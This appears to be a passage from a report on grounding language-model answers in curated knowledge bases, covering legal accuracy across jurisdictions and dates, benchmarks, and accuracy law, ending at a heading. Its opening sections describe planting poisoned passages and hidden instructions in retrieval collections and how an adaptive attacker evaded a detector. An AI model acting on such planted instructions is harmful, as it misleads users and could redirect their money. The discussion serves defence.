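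A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most planted text. Kumar and Sahaym built one that at first missed no planted medical passages. After they altered the passages, it still ranked planted text above genuine text with an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted passages because their scores had dropped below the fixed threshold, though they mostly stayed above those of genuine passages. A threshold set to block 5% of genuine passages would have missed only 32.1%. A deployer can set such a threshold using documents it knows to be genuine, but this won't stop a determined attacker. When they simulated an attacker who knew how the detector worked, 97.7% of the planted documents got past it.

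*RAGSentinel* points out that a filter that judges a document only by its text is relying on evidence the attacker wrote. How the document entered the collection is better evidence, because the deployer controls that process.

### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

Write permissions are therefore the most important protection for a curated collection. The rental company might let only the compliance manager and one deputy change the live index, with each approving the other's additions. Emails from tenants, uploaded files and copied web pages would stay out unless one of them had reviewed the text. An outsider would then have to deceive a reviewer or break into an account. Permissions don't stop a careless or dishonest employee who has access, but they leave far fewer people to investigate.

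Provenance records show where each document came from, who added it and when, but they are useful only if an attacker can't write them. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker controls all of a document's text and any details it gives about itself, so a planted page could list the Washington State Legislature as its issuer. The company's software should instead fill in the issuer field from the address it downloaded the file from, and the "added by" field from the employee's login. If the company finds a planted document, it can use these records to find everything else from the same account. With the log of retrieved passages, it can also identify the tenants who received an answer based on that document.

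Tracking provenance does not expose a well-written falsehood from a legitimate source, a limit Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge by excluding that case from their study. If someone altered the legislature's own page, the company's record would correctly show where the false text came from. The nightly hash comparison would at least alert the compliance manager that the page had changed.

Separating sources limits which answers a planted document can affect. The company can keep approved law and policy in one index and outside material in another, and answer questions about legal rights only from the first. A lease that a tenant uploads should be available only in that tenant's conversation. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* treats this kind of authorisation as a separate layer of defence, alongside provenance controls, filters and limits on how much a retrieved passage can influence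 the model. Restricting access also protects privacy, since a tenant's search can't return another tenant's records.

Some systems also separate passages from one another. The model answers from each passage alone, and software combines the answers, so one planted passage gets only one vote. This works if several genuine passages contain the answer. It works poorly for the rental company, because the current deadline may appear in only one statute, in which case two planted passages would outvote it.

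Limiting what the assistant can do is a safer defense against hidden instructions than marking retrieved text as material to read and not obey, because a model may ignore the marking, as it may ignore any instruction. If the assistant can look up a deposit but only a staff member can change the bank account for the refund, a planted instruction can't redirect the money by itself.

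## How the correct answer depends on jurisdiction

An assistant can mislead a tenant by giving the current law of the wrong state, even without an attack, a missed passage or a misreading. The deposit question has had one answer so far only because the rental company operates in a single state. If someone asks a general chatbot, "How many days does my landlord have to return my deposit?", the answer depends on where the home is.

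Landlords have 30 days to return a security deposit in Washington and 21 calendar days in California. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) quotes the California deadline from section 1950.5 of the Civil Code, and Tellus' renter guide, *Your Security Deposit Rights in California*, gives the same deadline.

| Tenancy | Deadline | Counting starts |
|---|---|---|
| Home in California | 21 days | When the tenant has moved out |
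| Home in Washington | 30 days | When the agreement has ended and the tenant has moved out |
| Mobile home space in Washington | 14 days | When the agreement has ended and the tenant has moved out |
| Home in Washington, older text of the statute | 21 days | When the agreement has ended and the tenant has moved out |

The deadline depends on when the count starts as well as on the number of days. Suppose a tenant has paid rent through September 30, when the agreement ends, but moves out on September 10. A California landlord would have until October 1, and a Washington landlord until October 30.

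The last row comes from Casemine's online copy of *Wash. Rev. Code § 59.18.280*, which has the statute's former wording. A Washington tenant who hears "21 days" may therefore be getting California's current rule or Washington's old one. Both are real rules, so a grounding check would pass either answer.

For some questions, an authority sets the correct answer for a particular territory and period. Legislatures set tax rates, agencies set benefit amounts, and regulators decide which medicines a pharmacy may sell. Authorities also set official procedures and addresses, including the Vietnamese addresses that changed overnight in 2025. The reference answer to such a question is incomplete without a place and a date.

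### Establishing the place

The system has to identify which jurisdiction's rules apply before it searches. For a rental deposit, this depends on where the home is, not where the tenant is. Someone who has moved from Seattle to Los Angeles and asks about their old apartment needs Washington law, even though their phone is in California. For a benefit, the relevant fact may be where the person lives, and for a medicine, where the pharmacy is. The deployer has to decide which fact determines the jurisdiction for each subject. If the tenant has logged in, the system can take the address from the tenancy record. Otherwise it has to prompt the tenant for it.

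Relying on the model to ask for missing facts is risky. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, reports on SG-LegalClarify, a test of 19 models on Singapore law. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions and left necessary facts out of 760 of them. For example, the penalty for speeding on an expressway depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. The models could get the missing facts by asking a simulated user.

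Without web search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete ones. All the scenarios were about Singapore, so the test doesn't measure how often models ask which country's law applies. But a model that doesn't ask for a missing fact such as a driver's speed may well also fail to ask where a home is. A deployer can avoid the problem by making location a required field, so that the software won't search without it.

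The territory filter also has to account for levels of government, because city, state and federal rules can all apply to a home in Seattle. Admitting only documents labelled "Seattle" would exclude Washington's deposit statute, while admitting everything labelled "United States" would let in California's. Place names can also be ambiguous, since "Georgia" is both a country and a US state.

Foreign documents are sometimes worth keeping. *SG-LegalCite* (2026) explains that only domestic precedents bind Singapore's courts, but foreign ones can be persuasive. A research tool for Singapore lawyers should therefore label an English judgment as persuasive instead of excluding it. An assistant for tenants has less use for foreign judgments and can leave them out.

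Finally, the reply should name the law it applied, as in "Under Washington State law as of December 5, 2026, your landlord has 30 days." If the system has the wrong state, the tenant can then see the mistake, which they couldn't do if the reply were only "30 days."

### Accuracy in three cities

Models also answer legal questions more accurately for some places than for others. To measure this, Curran and colleagues needed questions that made sense everywhere, because statutes in different countries don't match up one to one. They borrowed functionalism from comparative law, which starts from a practical problem and compares how different legal systems solve it.

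Researchers took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each one without local terms such as "DMV", then set it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without retrieval, to answer each problem, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. A minor hallucination was a summary that was accurate in most essential respects, and a major one was anything worse.

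| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any hallucination, housing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

Gemini answered a quarter of the time that no written law applied, and these rates count those answers as free of hallucination. Excluding them raises the rates to about 50%, 61% and 68%, with the cities in the same order.

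Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. The most common error was citing a real law with the wrong subsection or an incorrect summary. When asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial, one model cited a real section of a New South Wales act and said it allowed an arrest warrant. The section lets an offender apply to the Supreme Court after losing parole. Checking only that the cited act exists would not have caught this error.

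The lawyers graded the summaries, not the advice, so the rates don't show how many people would have received a wrong answer. In the Los Angeles version of the deposit question, the model correctly gave 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) when the rule was in (h)(1), which counted as a minor hallucination. Legislatures often renumber subsections when they amend a statute, so the citation may have been right when the developer collected the training text.

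Curran and colleagues suggest that models do worse on smaller jurisdictions because the web contains less text about their laws. Their best evidence comes from Australia, where the models made errors in 39% of responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationally, and in all 32 that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Population can't be the whole explanation, because England has more people than California and the models did worse on London than on Los Angeles. California's rules are also spread across fewer laws. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, so they had fewer to confuse when answering about Los Angeles. The scenarios may also suit American law better, because the forum they came from has many American users.

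Those models date from late 2024, and newer ones are surely better at law, but local detail still seems to be a weakness. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports on a test of 23 models by the evaluation company Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law. A good test result in one jurisdiction is therefore weak evidence about performance in another, so a rental company that expands into California needs new test questions.

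### Comparing several jurisdictions

Some users want the rules of more than one jurisdiction. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a retrieval system for comparing how governments regulate AI. The system holds 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, and 45 of those jurisdictions have only one document each.

The system first identifies the jurisdictions in the question. If there is one, it discards passages from everywhere else and favours enacted law over proposals and policy papers. It multiplies a passage's distance from the question by 0.6 if the passage is enacted law and by 0.8 if it is a bill, so an enacted law at a distance of 1.0 moves to 0.6 and ranks above a policy paper at 0.7. Without this step, the search often ranked reports about a law above the law itself.

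Ford and colleagues tested the system on 50 questions, half about a single jurisdiction and half comparing several. One comparison question failed because the software didn't recognise the places in it. The scores for the other 49 are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness measures grounding, and relevancy measures how well the answer addresses the question.

| Questions | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
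|---|---|---|
| One jurisdiction | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparisons | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Comparisons were as well grounded as other answers but less useful, mainly because the search often found material for only one of the places being compared. Similarity search scores each passage separately, so the scores don't reflect whether the passages together cover every place in the question. Suppose a manager asks for a comparison of deposit rules in Washington and California, and the search keeps the five closest passages. If six Washington passages are slightly closer in wording to the question than California's statute, all five will be from Washington.

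To balance the results, the system takes the best passage from each jurisdiction in turn. This fails if one jurisdiction has no useful passage among the initial candidates. When asked to compare the AI strategies of Egypt and India, the system found plenty about Egypt but only brief mentions of India, although the collection contained two Indian documents. It reported that it could not make a full comparison. The answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness and zero for relevancy, though the zero is harsh for an honest answer. Ford and colleagues suggest searching each jurisdiction separately and then combining the results. This seems the obvious remedy, since India's passages would no longer compete with Egypt's.

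GPT-4 produced all of these scores, and they don't measure legal correctness. An answer comparing the UK with Canada scored 0.97 for relevancy and 0.8 for faithfulness, even though it described Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of an emerging framework. The act was only a bill, and it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

If the system finds nothing for a member of the European Union, such as Ireland, it searches EU law. This works for EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state, but directives leave much of the detail to national legislation. When the system uses this fallback, it should therefore tell the user that the answer is based on EU law and that national rules may add to it.

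### Choosing the date

The validity filter described earlier keeps only rules that are in force today, but many legal questions are about the past. If a tenancy ended several years ago, the tenant probably needs the deadline that applied then.

De Martim gives an example from Brazil. Article 6 of the constitution lists social rights, and an amendment added housing in 2000. If someone asks whether the constitution included a right to housing in 1999, the correct answer is no, but a system that retrieves the current article will answer yes and cite the constitution. To answer correctly, a system has to take the date from the question and use the version in force then. This takes extra work because an amending law usually gives only the new wording, so someone has to apply each amendment to reconstruct the full text for a past date.

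The law can also change while its text stays the same. Brazil's constitution has protected the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988, but the courts have repeatedly changed their view of whether a convicted person can go to prison after losing a first appeal but before the judgment is final.

| Year of ruling | Prison before a final judgment? |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Allowed |
| 2009 | Not allowed |
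| 2016 | Allowed |
| 2019 | Not allowed |

A knowledge base that held only the constitution would return the same passage for all four periods. De Martim therefore wants each ruling recorded as an event that changes the state of the law, with a date and a link to the provision. A deployer can test a system by asking about a provision as it stood on a past date. The system should return the version and interpretation that applied then, or reply that none did. When a new law seems to override an old one without expressly repealing it, de Martim argues that the system should flag the conflict for a person and not resolve it silently.

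A single lawsuit can require medical knowledge from two different dates. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system to help Japanese judges with medical cases. Suppose a doctor treated a patient in 2021 and the hearings end in 2026. To decide whether the doctor was negligent, the court has to apply the medical standards of 2021, because the doctor could not have followed later guidance. To decide whether the treatment caused the injury, it should use the best knowledge available in 2026. A system that always preferred the newest source would get negligence wrong, and one that always used sources from the date of treatment could get causation wrong.

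Japanese procedure also limits which sources the system may use. Judges decide civil cases on the claims and evidence that the parties submit, and can't rely on private knowledge. They may use specialist knowledge without evidence only if the relevant experts have critically examined it and the parties have a chance to contest it. Ishihara and colleagues would therefore restrict the search to sources that meet this standard and give both parties equal access to them. They would also treat any statement from the model's weights as inappropriate, because what a model learned in training can easily be out of date. No experiments have tested whether a model would comply with this design.

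### Singapore's national benchmarks

Most legal tests cover a few large jurisdictions, so a deployer elsewhere may have no published results to consult. Singapore is trying to fill this gap for itself and its neighbours. In January 2026, IMDA listed three knowledge tests among the benchmarks in development, covering general facts about Singapore, Singapore law, and general facts about the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It planned to release the two Singapore tests during 2026 in Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, and the ASEAN test in stages from 2026. The list had no legal benchmark for ASEAN. Such a benchmark would have to cover the separate legal systems of all ASEAN members.

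The legal work has advanced furthest. In July, Scale AI (2026) announced that it was developing a benchmark for Singapore law with IMDA. The two introduced the benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, on November 12 and plan to release part of it publicly. Sehwag does not say that SG-LegalClarify is the legal benchmark on IMDA's list, so the one planned for Moonshot may be a separate test.

Without web search, the models met 53.8% of the mandatory criteria on average, and the best model met 69.8%. With search, the average rose to 63.0% and the best score to 77.8%, but the models still met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the correct rule. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time. They reached a wrong one 32.1% of the time and otherwise gave no conclusion.

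The benchmark does not test the models on the same problems under another country's law, so it can't show whether Singapore's law is unusually hard for them. It also doesn't measure how well the models would do if given the relevant statutes, which a deployer with a curated collection would want to know.

A related test, GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, does supply documents. It applies KnowOrNot's method to 331 questions from Singapore government policy documents. A score of 61% puts a model in the top third.

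National benchmarks also need upkeep. An amendment can make a reference answer wrong, and the test will then penalise models that answer according to the new law. A deployer should check when someone last reviewed the answers.

### When official sources are in dispute

A government source is weaker support for an answer in a benchmark of national facts than for a deposit deadline. Washington's legislature made the deadline 30 days by enacting it, so the statute's text is conclusive unless a court rules otherwise. Publishing a death toll or an account of a war doesn't make it true, so a government's statement is only evidence, and sometimes the government has an interest in the answer.

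The two kinds of question can concern the same subject. A country's medicines regulator decides whether a pharmacy there may sell a drug, but whether the drug works depends on clinical evidence, and regulators can disagree about the answer. De Martim similarly separates which legal rules apply from what happened, and proposes strict retrieval rules only for the former.

An ASEAN benchmark will need a rule for questions whose correct answer depends on jurisdiction. Cambodia and Thailand, both ASEAN members, disagree about parts of their border. If the reference answer came from either government, the other's position would be scored as a hallucination. It would be better to leave the question out or require an answer that describes both claims.

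Deployers can take a similar approach by keeping the attribution in the answer. An assistant can state a statutory deadline and cite the statute, but it should name the source of a contested claim in the sentence itself, as in "According to Thailand's government".

A system can attribute each account to its source and still treat some accounts as more credible than others. When NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about the monastery that Russia had shelled, an answer that gave both versions without weighing the evidence would have helped the propaganda. The conditions in Japanese courts are a reasonable guide, since they require critical examination by experts and a chance for the parties to object. A public service could publish its list of sources and let people challenge them. This matters most when a government department deploys the system, because it may be choosing the sources for a dispute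 to which it is a party.

Some countries legally require published maps to show disputed borders as their governments claim them. An assistant can use such a statute to tell a publisher what a map must show to be sold there, but if a student asks where the border is, the statute shows only what the government claims.

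## What guidance and statutes ask of deployers

A deployer's legal duty to give accurate answers depends on jurisdiction. In Ireland, an online shop may breach data protection law if its chatbot tells a customer they owe money they have already paid. In the United States, the same mistake is more likely to raise a consumer protection issue. Neither law prescribes how the shop should build its system. Voluntary guidance is more specific about methods, and some of it explicitly recommends grounding.

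### Voluntary guidance

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of the ten most serious security risks in different kinds of software. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models put misinformation ninth. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* (2025) recommends eight mitigations, and the first is retrieval-augmented generation drawing on "trusted external databases". Human oversight and cross-checking against outside sources come third, and automatic validation of important outputs comes fourth, though OWASP doesn't say the order reflects importance. The others include fine-tuning, clear warnings to users and staff training. None of the eight relies on the model's confidence in its own answer.

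OWASP released a new edition in August 2026, with misinformation in seventh place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the new entry covers incomplete and unsupported information as well as incorrect information. It recommends requiring outputs to be grounded in authoritative and current sources, and verifying claims before acting on them. "Current" is a useful addition because the 2011 text of Washington's deposit statute came from an authoritative source, so a deployer could have put it in a trusted database and fully followed the 2025 advice.

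The higher ranking comes from a change in method. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote of practitioners now counts for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data put it near the top, the widest gap for any entry. Vulnerability databases are not a representative sample of chatbot errors, so the data can't show how common false answers are, but it does suggest that security teams underrate the problem.

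The same list has an entry for retrieval, with weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in ninth place. These weaknesses can let attackers poison search results or infer what is in another customer's documents (SC Media, 2026). A deployer that adopts retrieval to reduce another risk on the list therefore has to manage this one too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts more weight on testing. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently, and notes that some commenters think "hallucination" wrongly attributes human characteristics to software. The term also covers output that diverges from the system's input, so an answer that contradicts a retrieved passage would count even if it were true.

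Several of the profile's suggested actions bear on factual accuracy:

- Compare outputs with "known ground truth data".
- Use fact-checking techniques, especially when information comes from several sources or unknown ones.
- Verify sources and citations before launch and during monitoring.
- Avoid drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests.

A deployer could take all four of these actions without a knowledge base, using a model that answers from its weights, but would still need an outside source to test the answers against. NIST mentions retrieval as a design choice to document, and asks organisations to verify that the data behind it is grounded.

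The profile's discussion of information integrity comes closer to describing a grounded system. It adopts a 2022 White House definition under which high-integrity information can be linked to its original source and "creates reasonable expectations about when its validity may expire". The document records described earlier, with an issuer, a version and validity dates, would meet most of that definition. NIST also advises organisations that buy their models, as most deployers do, to check vendor contracts for unusual terms that shift liability, ask for notice of serious incidents, and plan a fallback that may include handling requests by hand.

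Singapore's Starter Kit, also voluntary, mainly recommends testing before launch. IMDA defines the risk as incorrect or fabricated output about universal facts or specific sources such as company policies, so the definition covers both accuracy and grounding. If an application uses retrieval, that is one of the components to test. Each organisation sets its own pass threshold, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. This is sensible, but it lets a careless deployer choose a threshold its system already meets. Publishing the threshold with the results would make this harder to get away with.

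Model providers give the most practical advice. Anthropic's developer guide to reducing hallucinations suggests letting the model say it doesn't know, having it quote relevant passages from a long document before it answers, and having it withdraw any claim it can't support with a quotation. Developers can also instruct the model to use only the documents they supply. The guide also suggests running the same prompt several times and looking for inconsistencies, but this is self-assessment and misses errors that the model repeats. The guide warns that no technique removes hallucinations entirely and tells developers to validate critical information. OpenAI's guide to improving accuracy recommends retrieval when a model lacks recent or private facts, and fine-tuning when it behaves inconsistently.

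### Results or reasonable measures

Binding laws are less specific than this guidance. Some require a correct result, and others require only reasonable efforts to achieve one. A maintained knowledge base and a grounding check are good evidence that the deployer made reasonable efforts, but if the law requires a correct result, they reduce the risk of a breach without excusing one.

| Law | Who owes the duty | What it requires | Applies in December 2026? |
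|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | An "appropriate level of accuracy" | No |
| EU and UK GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | Accurate personal data, and "every reasonable step" to correct errors | Yes |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 4 | Organisations offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Effective measures to improve accuracy | Yes |
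| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Most businesses | No deceptive acts or practices | Yes |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit bureaus and similar agencies | "Reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | Yes |
| US Regulation DD | Banks advertising deposit accounts | Advertisements that are not misleading or inaccurate | Yes |

None of these provisions mentions retrieval.

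### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and how it was measured. What is appropriate depends on the system's purpose. Because a level of accuracy describes many outputs together, a system could meet Article 15 and still give some people wrong answers. Grounding may well be the easiest way to reach the declared level, but a provider could also reach it by other means.

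The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery were also delayed by 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments.

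Article 15 is a duty on providers, but a deployer can also be a provider. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if it bought the underlying model. A company that builds its own retrieval system could easily qualify. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that place systems on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

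Deployers of high-risk systems will have their own duties under Article 26, also from December 2027 for most deployers. They will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which seems to include retrieved passages. On that reading, the duty would cover the contents of a deployer's knowledge base. But it would only partly address the problem of outdated documents, because a superseded statute can still be highly relevant to the question.

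The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and tools that help judges research the law. Most customer chatbots will not be subject to the rules for these uses. A system like the one Ishihara and colleagues proposed for Japanese judges would be high-risk in the EU, but an assistant that only answers tenants' questions about deposits would not.

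Article 50 does apply to ordinary chatbots. It requires providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cobalt, a law firm, points out that the transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026, despite delays to other rules. An assistant can meet the disclosure requirement by introducing itself as an AI, even if it then gives the wrong deadline.

### False statements about people

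Data protection law is already in force and covers chatbots of every risk level, but only when they handle personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and says "every reasonable step must be taken" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The principle therefore lies somewhere between a duty to ensure accuracy and a duty to make reasonable efforts toward it. People can also demand the correction of false data about themselves.

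The duty of accuracy falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which will often be the deployer. Suppose a letting agency in Dublin runs an assistant for its tenants. If the assistant tells a tenant that they owe €400, that is personal data and has to be accurate. If it misstates the general deadline for returning deposits, the accuracy principle doesn't apply, although consumer law might.

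Grounding suits this duty well. If the assistant takes the balance from the tenant's account record, the agency has a specific entry to check. If that entry is wrong, the agency still has to correct it, but later answers should then reflect the correction.

A model that answers from its weights has no knowledge base entry to correct. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) recounts how a Norwegian user asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it invented a story that he had murdered his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in 2025, alleging that its system produced inaccurate personal data. A 2024 noyb complaint concerned a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block the data from appearing but could not correct it.

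By the time of the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and noyb acknowledged that it no longer produced the murder story. Grounding had apparently fixed the output, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. The legal relevance of that objection depends on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, while the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that it depends on the model. If the weights do contain personal data, improving the answer through web search may not be enough to comply with data protection law.

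National regulators have started to name methods for meeting the GDPR's accuracy principle. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's authority lists retrieval-augmented generation, confidence thresholds and human review. This comes closest to an official endorsement of grounding under the GDPR, although the list also includes confidence thresholds, a form of self-assessment. Belgium's authority refers more generally to reasonable steps. A report for the European Data Protection Board recommends measuring accuracy, and for AI agents it distinguishes the accuracy of each step from that of the final result. For example, an agent asked for a tenant's balance can give the correct amount after reading another tenant's file if both tenants owe the same.

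The United Kingdom kept the same principle in its own version of the GDPR. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the view that a system's purpose determines how accurate its outputs need to be. A model that helps game designers invent storylines doesn't necessarily need accurate outputs, but one that summarises customer complaints does. In its guidance on AI, the ICO also says that a system doesn't have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply, and it advises organisations to record inferences about people as inferences, not facts.

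This approach matches the limits on grounding described at the start, and it doesn't require retrieval. A deployer whose chatbot summarises complaints could comply by having staff check each summary. But the obvious safeguard is to compare every claim with the original complaint, and software can do most of that comparison.

### China's generative AI measures

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, requires providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. An April 2023 draft had required the content itself to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could have met reliably.

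"Provider" has a broader meaning in the Chinese rules than in the EU's. It covers organisations that use generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China, even if the model is another company's. A bank with a customer chatbot therefore has the duty itself, but a tool that only the bank's staff use falls outside the Measures.

A maintained knowledge base would probably count as an effective measure. But Article 4 also requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and bans several categories of content, including anything that harms national unity, so a grounded and accurate answer can still be illegal. For example, a deployer in China might not be allowed to answer a question about a disputed border by only stating each side's claim.

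### United States law

No general federal statute requires a language model's answers to be accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe American law on the subject as a "fragmented patchwork" of consumer protection, competition and sectoral rules. They consider it more flexible than EU law but less coherent.

The broadest of these rules is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company intended it to. If a retailer's chatbot routinely promises refunds that the retailer refuses to pay, having a knowledge base behind the chatbot is in principle no defence. However, the commission is more likely to act against a pattern of false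 statements than one bad answer, and grounding should make such a pattern less likely.

Consumer protection law also covers what a company claims about its AI. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Deployers could face similar action if they advertise an assistant as "hallucination-free", as some vendors of legal research tools did, because even a perfect grounding score would not support that claim.

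Under a Utah statute, a business that violates the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement.

Sector rules can be stricter and more precise. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus, to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information in their reports. If an agency used a model to summarise people's credit files, an obvious procedure would be to check every claim in a summary against the file. The agency would find it hard to argue that relying on the model's stated confidence was a reasonable substitute.

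Regulation DD, which covers bank deposit accounts, applies to the savings account advertisement that needed an invented slogan and a real interest rate. It prohibits bank advertisements that are "misleading or inaccurate". This duty concerns what the advertisement says, so one that copied an outdated rate sheet exactly would still breach it.

### The case for a duty to tell the truth

All these duties leave large gaps. A general chatbot that gives a student a subtly wrong account of a historical event probably breaches none of them. Wachter et al. (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that the law should fill this gap. They call the problem "careless speech", meaning output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual errors, misleading references or biased information.

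Wachter et al. reviewed EU human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability rules, and found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth. They are concerned mainly with harm that accumulates. A single small error may hurt nobody enough to justify a lawsuit, but millions of them could gradually degrade what people know and make it more uniform.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a legal duty on providers of both general-purpose and specialised models to reduce careless speech and align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. It cites as precedents the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case about defamatory suggestions from Google's autocomplete.

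EU liability law has changed since they wrote, but the changes don't address their concern. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not cover a tenant who lost money because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline, or the broader harm of a society becoming slightly worse informed.

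A legal duty on providers to make their models truthful might give deployers models that decline to answer more often and invent fewer references. But no provider can make a model truthful about one landlord's fees, so the deployer would still need a source for them. A harder problem is who decides what is true, because the duty could give governments a new way to punish answers they dislike, such as those about a contested border or a death toll. Requiring democratic processes would guard against this only in countries that have them.

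### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint in *Accuracy paradox*. They cite Wachter et al. but direct their criticism at regulators and companies in general, which they think already rely too much on accuracy. They worry that regulators will treat a good score as proof of safety, and that pursuing a good score may create harms the score doesn't measure. They don't oppose making models more accurate.

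Part of the argument is that people trust a system more and check it less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. Li and colleagues point out that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% is a serious problem in law or medicine if users can't tell which answers are wrong.

Whether a more accurate system lets more errors past its users depends on how much less they check. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and users check 90% of all answers and notice every error in those they check. Ten errors get past them. A better system gives only 20 wrong answers, but if users check just 10%, 18 errors get through. If they still checked half the answers, only ten would. The paradox is possible, but it requires a very large drop in checking. It is most plausible for services whose users hardly ever see an error. A working link beside each claim could either encourage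 checking or make it seem unnecessary.

Li and colleagues also argue that accuracy is not the same as truth. An invented reference may name a real scholar and a real journal, with a title that fits the topic, even though the article doesn't exist. A check of the separate parts would pass it. This is a strong objection to crude accuracy tests but a weaker one to grounding, because a grounding check would look for the article itself and not find it.

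A grounding check would miss other harms on their list, such as answers that flatter the user, oversimplify a complicated subject or give the impression that experts agree when they don't, because each sentence in such an answer can have a source. Li and colleagues add that ground truth itself depends on decisions about which material is available, indexed and easy to verify. This is especially true of a curated knowledge base. If the rental company left out the penalty for late refunds, its assistant could still score 100% for grounding, and an accuracy test written from the same documents would not reveal the omission either.

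The proposed remedies include more varied sources, more transparency, more control for users, and systems that express uncertainty. A model's own expressions of doubt are often a poor guide to its errors. A deployer can express uncertainty more reliably by using its records to show when someone last checked the document, whether another source contradicts it, and which relevant documents the system could not open.

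## How courts assign responsibility for false outputs

A deployer can follow all of this guidance and still have to defend an answer in court. Judges have so far mostly asked whether anyone had good reason to believe the false answer, whether the company took reasonable care, and what harm followed. They have shown limited interest in how the system produced the answer. Grounding has not been decisive in any of the best-known rulings, though some touch on it.

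### An airline's chatbot

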